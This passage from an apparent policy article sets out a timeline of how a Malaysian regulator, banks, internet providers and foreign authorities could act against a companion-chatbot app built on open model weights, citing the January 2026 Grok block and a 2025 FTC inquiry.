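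| Day 13 | Malaysian internet providers | A block on the app's website and servers | About a day | Yes |
| Day 14 | Malaysian banks and the card networks | An end to payments | Up to 30 days | Banks yes, networks no |
| Day 14 | The company running the model | An end to service for this customer | Unknown | No |
| Day 30 | US Justice Department, through Malaysia's attorney general | Account records and logs | About 10 months | Yes, if an American court agrees |
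| Any time | The Chinese developer | Safer training in the next version | Perhaps never | No |

Several of these times are rough estimates, but the Grok case supports those in the middle of the table. The Malaysian regulator sent X and xAI notices on January 3 and 8, found their replies inadequate and blocked Grok on January 11, eight days after the first notice. The 30-day figure for payments comes from the study of spam sellers, whose accounts usually closed within a month of a complaint. Brand owners made those complaints, so a foreign regulator may wait longer.

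The preservation request and the tests come before the notice because a seller that knows about the investigation may delete its logs or change the chatbot's behavior overnight. If the regulator thought a child was in immediate danger, it could reverse this order and block the app on the first day, at the risk of losing evidence.

Within about two weeks, most Malaysians could no longer use the app in the ordinary way. Unless the seller cooperated, the regulator would probably need about a year to learn who was behind it. Meanwhile, the seller could relaunch the app under a new name, or another company could build the same thing on the same weights. Removing the model from Hugging Face would require invoking the site's own rules, and the companies already running it would keep their copies.

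An American regulator could act without the treaty. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots within 45 days. The AI Office could question the Chinese developer about the model, though a national authority would have to handle the app. Beijing could order the developer to retrain the model, but the app isn't sold in China and none of the teenagers are Chinese.
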